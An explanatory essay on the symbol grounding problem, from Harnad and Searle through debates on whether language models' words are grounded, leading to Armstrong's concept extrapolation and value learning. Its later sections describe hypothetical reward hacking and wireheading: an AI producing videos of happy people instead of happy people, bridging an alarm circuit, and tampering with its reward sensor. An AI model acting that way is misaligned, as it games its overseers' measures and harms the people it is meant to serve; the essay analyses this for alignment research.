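# Symbol grounding in AI systems and whether concept extrapolation can partly resolve it

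## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the internal tokens of a system come to be about things in the world. A symbol is any token or variable that a system manipulates, such as a word, a number, or a pattern of activity in a neural network. Grounding is the connection that makes a symbol about something (a cat, a temperature, a person's happiness) rather than only related to other symbols. The problem comes from the philosophy of mind, where it served as an objection to the theory that thinking is computation. It also matters to engineers who train an AI to pursue a goal, because they must express that goal in symbols. If those symbols don't refer to what the engineers had in mind, the AI acquires a different goal, for example one about videos of happy people instead of happy people. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the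 field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has argued that "concept extrapolation" would partly ground such a goal. By this he means the ability to carry a concept from one model of the world to another in which the old definition no longer covers every case.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He challenged a theory then prominent in cognitive science, which held that the mind is a symbol system and thinking is the manipulation of symbols. He defined a symbol system by eight conditions. It has (1) arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, which it manipulates (2) by explicit rules that (3) are themselves made of tokens. The manipulation (4) depends only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings, and (5) consists of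 combining and recombining them. There are (6) simple tokens and (7) strings of simple tokens. Finally, (8) the whole system can be interpreted systematically, with tokens standing for objects and strings describing states of affairs.

The problem arises because the system's rules operate only on the shapes of its tokens, yet the tokens can be interpreted as meaning something. The system never uses that meaning, so it must be in the head of whoever interprets the tokens, much like the meaning of a printed book. Harnad asked how the meaning could be intrinsic to the system instead.

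He took one illustration from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he cannot read. Rules in English tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera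 and limbs. Searle replied that the camera's output would reach him as more Chinese shapes, and that he would not know where they came from or that some of the shapes he handed out drove the robot's motors.

Harnad illustrates the problem with a learner who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult, though perhaps not hopeless. People do decipher ancient scripts, but they draw on a first language and a lifetime of experience. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and he held that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in that position.

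The standard reply was that the symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way", with sensors attached like any other peripheral. Harnad thought that phrase hid nearly the whole problem, and he tried to explain the connection from the bottom up. He began with two human abilities, discrimination (judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ) and identification (giving a thing its category name).

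Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal analogues of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. For horses, these are copies of the shapes that horses project onto the retina, and the system compares two icons by superimposing them. Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system therefore also needs categorical representations, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from non-members they might be confused with. A few of these representations may be innate, but people learn most of them. The name "horse" attaches to the output of a detector for the features that distinguish horses.

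Names of this kind are only an inert list of categories until the system combines them into propositions, which gives them meaning in the full sense. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" inherits their grounding, and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. The rest of the vocabulary can then grow by definition, because the definitions ultimately rest on detectors rather than on more words.

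This design avoids Searle's answer to the robot reply. Searle argued that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols, but Harnad's icons are analogue copies, not symbols. The design may still not produce understanding. Harnad proposed a formal test (does the system meet the eight conditions?) and a behavioural test (can it discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to?), but conceded that passing both would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning.

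### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Searle's paper also attacks John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had written in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs." McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the inner structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

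McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the language of belief to study a thermostat. He claimed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. For example, when the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, so neither thermostat was in error.

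Searle held that the study of mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false. If McCarthy were right, he said, mind would be everywhere, and AI could never explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats or livers. McCarthy's reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), called this a misunderstanding. He ascribed beliefs only to systems best described that way, which excluded light switches and telephones. If a child is told that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, he argued, the child has learned something true. He added that thermostats belong in a theory of belief just as 0 and 1 belong in the number system, even though nobody would need numbers if those were the only two.

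McCarthy and Searle were largely answering different questions. McCarthy's criterion concerns what an observer gains from a description, while Searle wanted a property that the machine has whether or not anyone describes it. Harnad was closer to Searle on this point, arguing that one can interpret a thermostat as following a rule about 70 degrees, but the device contains no representation of the rule. McCarthy's candle example is still useful because it identifies a case where the thermostat's state doesn't match the room's temperature, and anybody can check that without first deciding what a belief is.

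### Two standards for a solution

Fifteen years after Harnad's article, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions in *Solving the symbol grounding problem* (2005) and rejected all of them. They tested each against the zero semantic commitment condition, or Z condition, which bars designers from building meanings into the agent in advance (innatism) and bars anyone who already understands meanings from supplying them from outside (externalism). They explained in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) that the agent may use sensors, motors, algorithms and even education, as long as none of these is already semantic. Harnad's scheme looks vulnerable to the ban on externalism, because he suggested that a neural network could learn the categories from feedback naming things, and someone who knows the names has to provide that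 feedback.

Taddeo and Floridi's own proposed solution is a robot named FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory. Whenever it turns left, or its light sensor registers a dark corner, the first of its two internal machines enters a particular state. The second machine attaches symbols to those states. A symbol therefore initially means the internal state that goes with an action. The action's purpose plays no part, since a purpose would build in meaning from the start. Critics have since argued that even this proposal breaches the Z condition.

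The Z condition may be too strict. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015), the philosopher Vincent Müller called it very strong and noted that it seems to exclude the way grounding arose in a living species, since evolution works through innate endowments and external resources. His earlier *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009) suggests why a purely computational mind could hardly meet it. If such a mind computes over meaningful symbols, the meanings were already there, and if it computes over meaningless ones, it has no process that is about anything and so cannot begin grounding them. Some meaning therefore has to be innate. Müller was arguing against the theory that the mind is a computer, but his argument also bears on machine learning. On a strict reading of the Z condition, a system that learns from examples sorted by people never grounds its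 symbols, however well it performs. Floridi and his co-authors reached a similar verdict in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), arguing that language models circumvent the problem without solving it.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is grounded with an audit. The auditor first declares the context, the kind of meaning at stake, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the population of situations used to judge it. In their main example, a household robot hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". The context is one kitchen with its layout and lighting, and the kind of meaning is reference to physical objects. Disturbances include misheard words, a change of light and a partly hidden mug. The population consists of kitchens held back for testing.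 The auditor then checks the system against several requirements, most of which yield a measurement.

Weak authenticity requires only that the mechanism linking words to meanings run inside the robot, so a planning program with a dictionary that its designers wrote by hand can qualify. Strong authenticity also requires that the robot acquired the mechanism through its own learning or evolution, as when it discovers by trial and reward that "cup" goes with cylindrical things it can grasp.

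Preservation concerns single words. If the robot's "red" slides towards orange under the evening lamps, it fails here, and nothing built on "red" can be trusted. Put formally, for every basic word w,

d(meaning the system gives w, intended meaning of w) ≤ ε

where d is a measure of distance between meanings and ε is the tolerance that the auditor allows. What d amounts to depends on the case. For a mug in a camera image it might be the share of overlap missing between the region the robot picks out and the region the mug really occupies.

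Faithfulness has two parts. The correlational part applies the same inequality to whole expressions: does the full command lead the robot to the mug that the speaker meant? A lookup table could manage that for a fixed list of commands, so the etiological part (the word means "concerning causes or origins") asks why the robot succeeds. Some internal mechanism M must have arisen because it improved success, and it must still be doing the work. The auditor can switch M off and look at the average loss:

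average of [Pr(success | M on) − Pr(success | M off)] ≥ η

with η a threshold fixed for the task. A robot whose learned vision module makes a marked difference to its success passes. A logical database whose designers simply stipulated what its terms mean does not, even if every answer is correct.

Robustness requires that small disturbances cause only small changes in meaning. A slightly dimmer lamp should not make the robot go to the kettle instead of the mug. Formal symbol systems do badly here because they have no intermediate states, so one mistyped letter turns "cat" into "car". Finally, compositionality requires that the meaning of a phrase come from its parts. A robot that learned "left of" and "behind" on different occasions should be able to find a red mug behind a bowl in an unfamiliar kitchen, even if it has never met that exact phrase. Compositionality is measured by the share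 of new combinations that the robot interprets within tolerance.

The audit produces a profile, in which accuracy on a fixed test is only one entry. Formal logic composes meanings perfectly but fails the etiological test, while human language, on Quigley and Maynard's assessment, meets all the requirements. The audit is far more usable than the Z condition, because a system can do better or worse and an engineer can see where. However, the auditor must already have the intended meaning to use as an input. This is easy for "mug", but for a term like "happiness", applied to situations nobody has yet encountered, the auditor may have no intended meaning to put into the formula.

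### Grounding as correlation

Armstrong's reframing goes back to the thermostat and leaves the question of belief aside. He thinks the debate has asked too much about how symbols could be grounded in theory and too little about whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular thing. Let X be a variable inside a system, x a variable in the world, and E a set of environments. X is a symbol for x in E to the extent that the two are correlated there. One way to measure this is mutual information,

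I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about x beforehand and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

The set E matters most in this definition. People who claim that a machine understands something usually give an example in which its symbol and the thing agree, while those who deny it give an environment in which they don't, such as the one with the candle. Both may be right about their own environments, so anyone making a claim about grounding has to specify the environments in which it is supposed to hold.

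Temperature is an awkward test case because people are not very good at sensing it. Armstrong's better example is detecting an intruder. Suppose a greenhouse starts out empty, and let x be whether a human is inside. The simplest detector is a door alarm that rings when the opening door breaks an electric circuit. It catches a careless burglar but misses one who climbs through a window. It also rings when nobody has entered, because the wind or an earthquake opened the door, or because somebody opened it and did not go in. Over this wider range of cases, the alarm tracks the circuit much more closely than it tracks the presence of people, so if its state means anything, it means that the circuit is broken.

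A camera that reacts to anything of roughly human size and warmth can detect an intruder who enters through the window. But an intruder can blind it by spraying the lens with paint that blocks infrared light, and a bear might set it off. The next detector is a human guard who looks in from time to time. People are very good at noticing other people, so it is hard to make the guard miss an intruder or raise a false alarm, though a false alarm is probably easier to cause. An intelligent adversary could still confuse or overwhelm the guard. Armstrong then considers a person with ample time and money, who can add cameras, alarms and crowds of onlookers, and finally a superintelligent robot with the same task.

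Each detector in the series tracks x across a much larger set of environments than the ones before it, but it can still fail in some environments where an earlier detector works. An intruder who paints over the lens and then walks in through the door evades the camera but trips the cheap alarm. Someone disguised as a table may get past the guard and still show up on the camera. Even the robot runs on an algorithm, and any algorithm goes wrong in some absurdly contrived environments where the simpler detectors happen to be right. So by this measure no symbol is perfectly grounded. Armstrong would compare detectors by the probability of the environments in which they work, given roughly what we believe about the world, and he would bet that the order of the series stays the same.

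This account would not satisfy Searle, because a variable can track burglars very well without anything in the system understanding what a burglar is. It also assumes we have already identified X and x, although finding the relevant variable inside a large neural network is hard and the word "human" is vague. But evidence can answer whether X tracks x, and for someone worried about what an AI will do, that question is arguably more urgent than whether the AI understands.

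### What a trained system has learned

Correlation leaves an ambiguity that appears in the simplest kind of machine learning. Suppose a neural network learns to sort pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its training data, the examples it learns from, are photographs that a person has labeled with the correct answers. The network learns to reproduce these labels by relying on features, which are properties of its input such as "black" or "pointed ears". By the end of training it sorts every photograph correctly, but this doesn't show whether it has learned to detect cats or to detect black.

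This question can't be answered from the training data, because every cat in it is black and every black thing in it is a cat. The network's output is therefore an equally good symbol for "cat" and "black". A photograph of a white cat would distinguish the two, but it is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from anything in the training data. Harnad's proposal already had this problem. His network would find the features that separate a category from "the sample of confusable alternatives it has encountered", and he noted that the result was provisional. In this training data, colour alone is enough to separate cats from everything else.

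Systems that plan and act raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Such a system has a world-model, which consists of the features it distinguishes, the situations it covers and the probabilities it assigns to them. The greenhouse alarm's world-model, if it has one at all, contains only the circuit and cannot represent a window, while the guard's includes people, disguises and motives. Engineers commonly give a system a goal through a reward function, a rule that scores situations and so defines what the AI is trained to bring about. The rule can only refer to features that the system represents or the sensors report. If the engineers award a point for every night the door circuit stays closed, an AI that pursues the score can earn every point while burglars enter through the window. It can also do so by bridging the circuit with wire and leaving the door open.

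## Are a language model's words grounded?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and uses the vectors to compute how likely each possible next token is. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The network is trained only on sentences about cats, not on cats themselves, so it seems to be in the position of Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. Yet it can answer questions about cats, often very well. Researchers remain deeply divided over whether such a model understands what it reads and writes, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

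### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone cannot supply meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it gradually picks up the patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers each islander while posing as the other.

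The octopus stands for the language model. Bender and Koller distinguished form, which is any observable realisation of language, from meaning, which requires connecting words to something outside language. The octopus receives only form, so they concluded that it couldn't learn meaning. They also expected its replies to reveal this. If a bear attacked one of the islanders and she urgently asked how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus couldn't help her because it had never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

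The prediction that the octopus couldn't give useful advice about a bear attack looks weak. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds two more islanders who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give good advice without ever touching a stick. Most people would be useless advisers in a bear attack, yet nobody concludes that they don't know what "stick" means. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observed that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so they retold the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. The remaining intuition is that even flawless messages from the octopus mean nothing in themselves,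 and that the islanders supply the meaning.

Gubelmann thinks this intuition comes from a mistaken theory. He distinguishes engineering problems, where a system lacks some ability, from philosophical ones, which would disappear if theorists stopped thinking about the matter in a certain way. Harnad's problem is philosophical. It arose for the theory that people think in an inner language of symbols, where it's fair to ask what gives those symbols their meaning. In Gubelmann's view, the meaning of English words consists in a community's norms for using them correctly rather than in a mapping from words to objects. Since there is no good reason to credit a language model with an inner language of thought, he concludes that the problem doesn't apply to it.

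Harnad replied to Gubelmann in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* that understanding a word takes the capacity to detect and interact with the thing it refers to, not just skill with names and descriptions. Gubelmann's view also leaves a practical gap. Norms of use are a good guide to ordinary cases, but an AI pursuing a goal may have to apply a word such as "happy" where speakers have no settled norm. This is an engineering problem by Gubelmann's own test, because it would remain whatever theory of meaning people held.

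### How many words need the world?

Harnad's argument about language models starts from dictionaries. Suppose a small dictionary defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big" and "huge" as "very big". The definitions of "big" and "large" are circular, so a reader who knows neither word learns nothing from them. But a reader who has learned either word from experience can work out the other, and then "huge".

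*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) describes this exercise carried out on real dictionaries. Harnad and his colleagues treated each content word (a noun, verb or adjective) as a point and drew an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They then looked for the smallest set of words that could define all the others, either directly or through words already defined. Harnad calls this a minimal grounding set, and it contains about 1,000 words. In graph theory it is a minimum feedback vertex set, the smallest set of points whose removal breaks every loop. A dictionary has many such sets, all within a kernel of about 10% of its words. The kernel is what remains after removing every word that the remaining words can define. In the small example, that means dropping "huge" and keeping "big" and "large".

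Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, which is learning a word from the things it refers to, from indirect grounding, which is learning it from a definition, as in his zebra example. A language model has no directly grounded words, so in his view it cannot have indirectly grounded ones, and training it on more text doesn't change that. He insists that its words are not grounded at all, not even partially. The model can still explain an unfamiliar word to a human reader, much as a dictionary does, because the reader already knows what the words in the explanation refer to.

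Harnad's criterion for grounding is a stronger form of the Turing test. The Turing test requires a machine to converse as a person does, and Harnad's version also requires it to deal with the things its words refer to, as capably as a person and with no time limit. The added requirement is meant to block Searle's argument. Searle could stand in for a chatbot by following its program, but he couldn't stand in for a robot, because seeing and grasping are not steps in a program. Harnad is unimpressed by partial measures, and in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* he compared a "hybrid" of robot and language model to a toddler with a dictionary.

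The figure of 1,000 words shows how little direct contact with the world would be needed if everything else came from definitions. But billions of sentences also record which things occur together, what happens after what, and which mistakes people make, most of which a dictionary leaves out. Harnad finds the performance of language models surprising and offers a few hunches about why they do so well. One is that, at a large enough scale, the form of sentences partly resembles what they describe. That resemblance would bring information about the world into text, although he doesn't count it as grounding.

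### Borrowed meaning

Floridi and his co-authors locate the missing piece more formally. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* compares two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can put the question to a language model and interpret its output. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

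P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that the model adds nothing the texts don't support. Air Canada's chatbot broke this rule when it told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved travellers that the airline did not have. It would still have broken the rule if it had given the real policy alongside the invented one. A support chatbot for the payments company Klarna also breaks it by explaining how to write Python code, even if the explanation is correct, because nothing in the company's customer-service material supports it.

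In this analysis, soundness still doesn't make the model grounded, because it lacks the further connection to the world that people have through their own experience. A writer who states that snow is white has usually seen snow, and can be asked to justify the claim. The model learns from such sentences that people say Paris is the capital of France, but Floridi and his co-authors deny that it thereby learns that Paris is the capital. They say the model circumvents the symbol grounding problem because its correct answers depend on grounding that human writers did earlier.

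Their verdict therefore doesn't depend on how well a model performs. Even a model that never made an unsupported claim would remain ungrounded, because it would still have contact with the world only through people. They would count a system as partly grounded if it developed its own connections to the world, for example through sensors or by acting in an environment and learning from the results. But they doubt that processing digital sensor data amounts to the kind of experience people have.

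### Can training tie a vector to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a more favourable conclusion by asking which kind of grounding is at issue. They separate five kinds that researchers often run together:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as "Paris" refers to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the motion of kicking.
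- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they check that they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to stored information, as when a program looks up an answer in a database.

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world rather than just to each other. This counts against Harnad's remedy, because a link between a word and an image in the same system is still a link between two internal states, and we would still have to explain how the image came to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A network trained on the recordings of millions of people could predict the next few seconds of such a stream, and its words would have rich connections to sights, sounds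 and movements. But like a language model, it would have learned from data that people produced through their own interactions with the world, so its access to the world would be no more direct.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two requirements for referential grounding from the philosophy of mind. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, usually because the thing causes it, directly or through a long chain. Second, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire and can't be wrong about it, because it has no such history of selection. A nerve cell that evolved to detect edges can be wrong, because detecting edges is its function.

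One argument is that language models get information about the world through testimony, as people often do. Hardly anybody has handled enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because others have passed on information about it. On this view, a language model receives and passes on information in the same way. This is a good reply to the demand for direct experience, although Harnad would say that people who learn about uranium from books already know what many of the words in the books refer to.

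The history is harder to establish, because the immediate task in training is to predict tokens, which are only pieces of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so when internal states help the model give true answers, training preserves them because of what they track. The model can therefore be wrong in a way smoke can't, because when it produces a falsehood, it fails at something it was supposed to do.

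But the raters can only reward answers that they judge to be true. In most of the training data, "true" and "convincing to the raters" apply to the same answers, just as "cat" and "black" applied to the same photographs. The history of selection may therefore show that the model's states acquired some function without showing which one. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't require the model to be accurate, only to have a standard that it can fail to meet. But it matters to anyone who relies on the answers whether that standard is truth or the raters' approval.

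The argument for grounding is more tentative for models trained only to predict text. When a network learns to predict legal moves in a board game, researchers can find internal states that encode the position on the board, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts. This example is the most favorable to the view because tracking the board clearly helps predict the next move. But it is also unusually simple, because the rules are exact and the list of moves determines the position, while no such list determines what makes people happy.

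In a post about the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the content of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien". The model may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing the world as people do. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide them successfully, and asked what the difference is. This repeats the dispute over McCarthy's thermostat. Someone who accepts both ingredients may have to grant that quite simple devices have a modest kind of reference.

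In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. He objects that an internal state described as carrying information about cats connects only to the description of cats, so the theory links representations only to other representations. Floridi and his co-authors accept that a model's states might track the world but consider this tracking parasitic on the grounding in the training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that if a model's states refer at all, they do so because the human practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations between words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations.

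Part of this disagreement is about whether indirect reference counts as reference, which no experiment will settle. But researchers can measure how much information about the world a model's vectors contain and what is missing.

### What the experiments measure

Several experiments, reviewed by Coelho Mollo and Millière, test whether the relations among a model's vectors match relations in the world. Liétard and colleagues (2021) used language models' representations of cities and countries to try to predict the places' coordinates and whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids out of text characters and showed models a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" matched to positions. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could apply the words to new grids, even rotated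 ones. They also gave it examples of colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, and it did well at supplying codes for names it hadn't been shown.

The results on rotated grids are the most informative, because a model that had only memorised how people use "north" in print would be unlikely to succeed on them. Still, these results concern relational grounding and the information that referential grounding would need. A match in structure is not enough for reference, because it is easy to find some mapping between two sets of things if any mapping is allowed. In the colour task, the researchers also supplied the mapping through their examples.

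Other studies look at sensorimotor knowledge using the Lancaster norms, for which 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words by how strongly each involves six kinds of perception, including sensations inside the body, and action with five parts of the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023) used these norms and a second set, the Glasgow norms, to compare people's ratings with ChatGPT's. It measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which shows how similarly two raters rank the words. ChatGPT, despite having no sensory experience, could match people in some domains, such as emotion, salience and how easily a word calls up a mental image. There was a noticeable gap in the sensorimotor domains, although it didn't simply grow with the amount of sensory or motor content in a concept.

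The model may reproduce people's ratings of "sad" better than their ratings of "grasp" because people write enough about sadness, but too little about how it feels to close one's fingers round a cup. This need not mean that "sad" is better grounded in the model. The Lancaster ratings also came from people thinking about familiar words, so a model could agree with all of them and still misjudge whether an actual person is sad in a situation unlike any in its training data.

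Two studies look at vectors instead of a chatbot's answers. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) measures how much of the Lancaster information is present in vectors that developers never trained to contain it. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) fits a regression from vectors learned from text to human ratings of some concepts, then tests its predictions on others. This design can detect information that a chatbot has but doesn't express. However, the link between the vectors and the senses comes from the human ratings used to fit the regression. Accurate predictions would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's premise that text carries information about perception. They wouldn't meet Harnad's criterion, because a system can predict that people associate "cup" with the hand without being able to pick up a cup.

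### Armstrong's forecast

Armstrong treated the grounding of language models as a practical question in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020). He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. It would be useless to us until we found a short text in both Linear A and English, but we could then learn a great deal from it. The short text adds very little information itself. It works because the encyclopaedia's author had symbols connected to the world, and so do we. A random string of characters could contain as much information, in the technical sense, as the encyclopaedia, but a key that turned it into a true account of the world would have to contain nearly all of that account itself.

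So text by a grounded author is potentially grounded in a way that random text is not. Armstrong also thought that the pattern of somebody's symbols is evidence about what they refer to. Suppose we suspect that a stranger's word "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If the stranger assigns snark a probability close to 1 when there is gavagai, gavagai is probably a rabbit. If the probability is close to 0, it is probably a meal. Armstrong gives text more credit here than Harnad does. But the person working out the meaning already has concepts of rabbits, meals and fur to match the words against, and a model that starts with text alone does not.

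Armstrong suspected that the symbols of GPT-3 and its successors were "almost certainly ungrounded". He compared two models that such a system might learn: a full physical model of humanity and enough of the surrounding universe to predict what people write, and a simplified model of how people produce text. He found it implausible that the GPT systems were modelling people at the level of electrons, so he took their success as evidence for the simplified model. As long as that model keeps succeeding, nothing pushes the system towards the physical one. Because a system that models how people write will write about as well as they do, he forecast that the series would level off at or near the best human ability.

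Armstrong also proposed giving GPT-3 all the physics papers up to 1904, the year before Einstein published special relativity, to test whether it or any successor could produce special and general relativity. He said he would be extremely surprised, and "mildly terrified", if one did, because it would have to understand in a grounded way what physics was.

The predicted ceiling has not held for the systems that grew out of GPT-3. By 2026 the strongest of them outperformed human experts at some tasks. But this doesn't refute the argument about text prediction, because developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. They also train models on human rankings, reward them for correct answers, and connect them to tools, programs that run code and sometimes robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images,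 language, the robot's own bodily state and its movements. Some of the internal states of these models persist because they help the robot act successfully. Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning and human ranking among the pressures that could push a system towards the physical model. His argument predicts a ceiling where such pressure is missing, and developers have added a good deal of it.

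The argument has a weakness even for pure text prediction. Much of what helps predict text lies between a full model of physics and a simplified model of human writing. A network can better predict the next move in a game if it keeps track of the board, and the next sentence of a travel guide if it represents which cities are near each other, without modeling electrons in either case. A simplified model of human writing may therefore contain many partial models of the things people write about, and those could be enough to combine known facts in ways no single writer had managed. Beating human experts is therefore weak evidence for or against grounding. A system might beat them in a formal subject such as mathematics, where checking a proof requires no contact with the world, and still connect the word "happy" to the wrong thing.

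The 1904 test is better suited to the question, but it is difficult to run fairly. Ordinary models from 2026 can't be used because their training text is full of relativity. Someone would have to train a model from scratch on old texts and check that they contained nothing later. There is far less text from before 1905 than today's models learn from, so a failure might show only that the model had too little data. A success could also be misleading, because Hendrik Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1904, and a model might reassemble the equations without working out what they implied. Armstrong suggested leaving out Lorentz's papers for this reason.

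A model's derivation of general relativity would be harder to explain away, since far less of that theory was in print. But even special relativity required a new definition of "at the same time" as well as new equations. Physicists before Einstein assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time for all observers or do not. Einstein's definition had to agree with the old one for slow-moving observers and also work where the old one failed. A model that produced such a definition from the old texts alone would have extended a concept to a new theory of the world, which is a more demanding test of what it had learned than any set of questions about cats.

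## Why does learning human values depend on grounding?

In Armstrong's main example, developers train an AI on videos, giving it a high reward for videos of happy people and a lower one for videos of sad people. They hope it will learn to make people happy (R1), but the same data also fit the goal of making videos of happy people (R2). A powerful AI that had learned R2 might fill the universe with such videos and do nothing for any actual person.

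The developers in this example are attempting value learning, which means having an AI infer from data what people want instead of writing it down themselves. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a person's values are a function V that assigns a value to every outcome the person cares about. The AI observes the person's behaviour, forms an estimate V′, and tries to maximise V′. But many different estimates fit the same behaviour. R1 and R2 both fit the videos but differ in what the reward is about. The developers meant the reward as a symbol for people's happiness, but in the training data it is an equally good symbol for what appears on the screen.

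### Why the data favour the videos

Armstrong discussed the example in 2022 in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. He treated R2 as the wireheading interpretation and said that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits perfectly.

R2 fits the labels perfectly because the developers label each video by watching it, so the label depends only on what the video shows. If a miserable actor smiles convincingly, they label the video "happy". If a contented man has a naturally gloomy face, they label his video "sad". R2 predicts both labels correctly, and R1 gets both wrong. R1 can fit as well as R2 only if everybody in the training videos looks the way they feel.

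More videos don't help, since someone would label those by watching them too. The developers could interview the people in the videos, which might expose the actor, and R2 in its original form would then make mistakes. But a slightly different goal, making videos of people who tell an interviewer that they are happy, would fit the new labels perfectly. Any check the developers use leaves some record, and the goal of producing that record fits the labels at least as well as the goal of making people happy.

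Wireheading means securing the signal that measures success instead of the success itself. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) limits it to interference with the measurement process, a special case of reward hacking (exploiting any flaw in a reward function). The distinction matters because developers can replace a poorly chosen measure with a better one, but to prevent wireheading in this narrow sense they have to keep the AI from controlling its own reward signal. Under the narrow definition, an AI that films cheerful actors is hacking its reward and one that plays a recording into its own camera is wireheading, but Armstrong uses the word for both.

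The narrow kind has a simple formal description in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Let s be the state of the world after the AI acts, and let ř be the reward that a person who observes s gives. The AI never receives ř itself. It receives

r = d_s(ř)

where d_s describes what happens to the reward on its way to the AI. If nothing has interfered, d_s leaves ř unchanged. If the AI has altered its sensor so that it always reports 1, then d_s(ř) = 1 whatever ř was. A chess program could therefore receive a reward of 1 by winning, when the judge awards 1, or by losing and tampering with the sensor, when the judge awards −1. The number r is the same in both cases.

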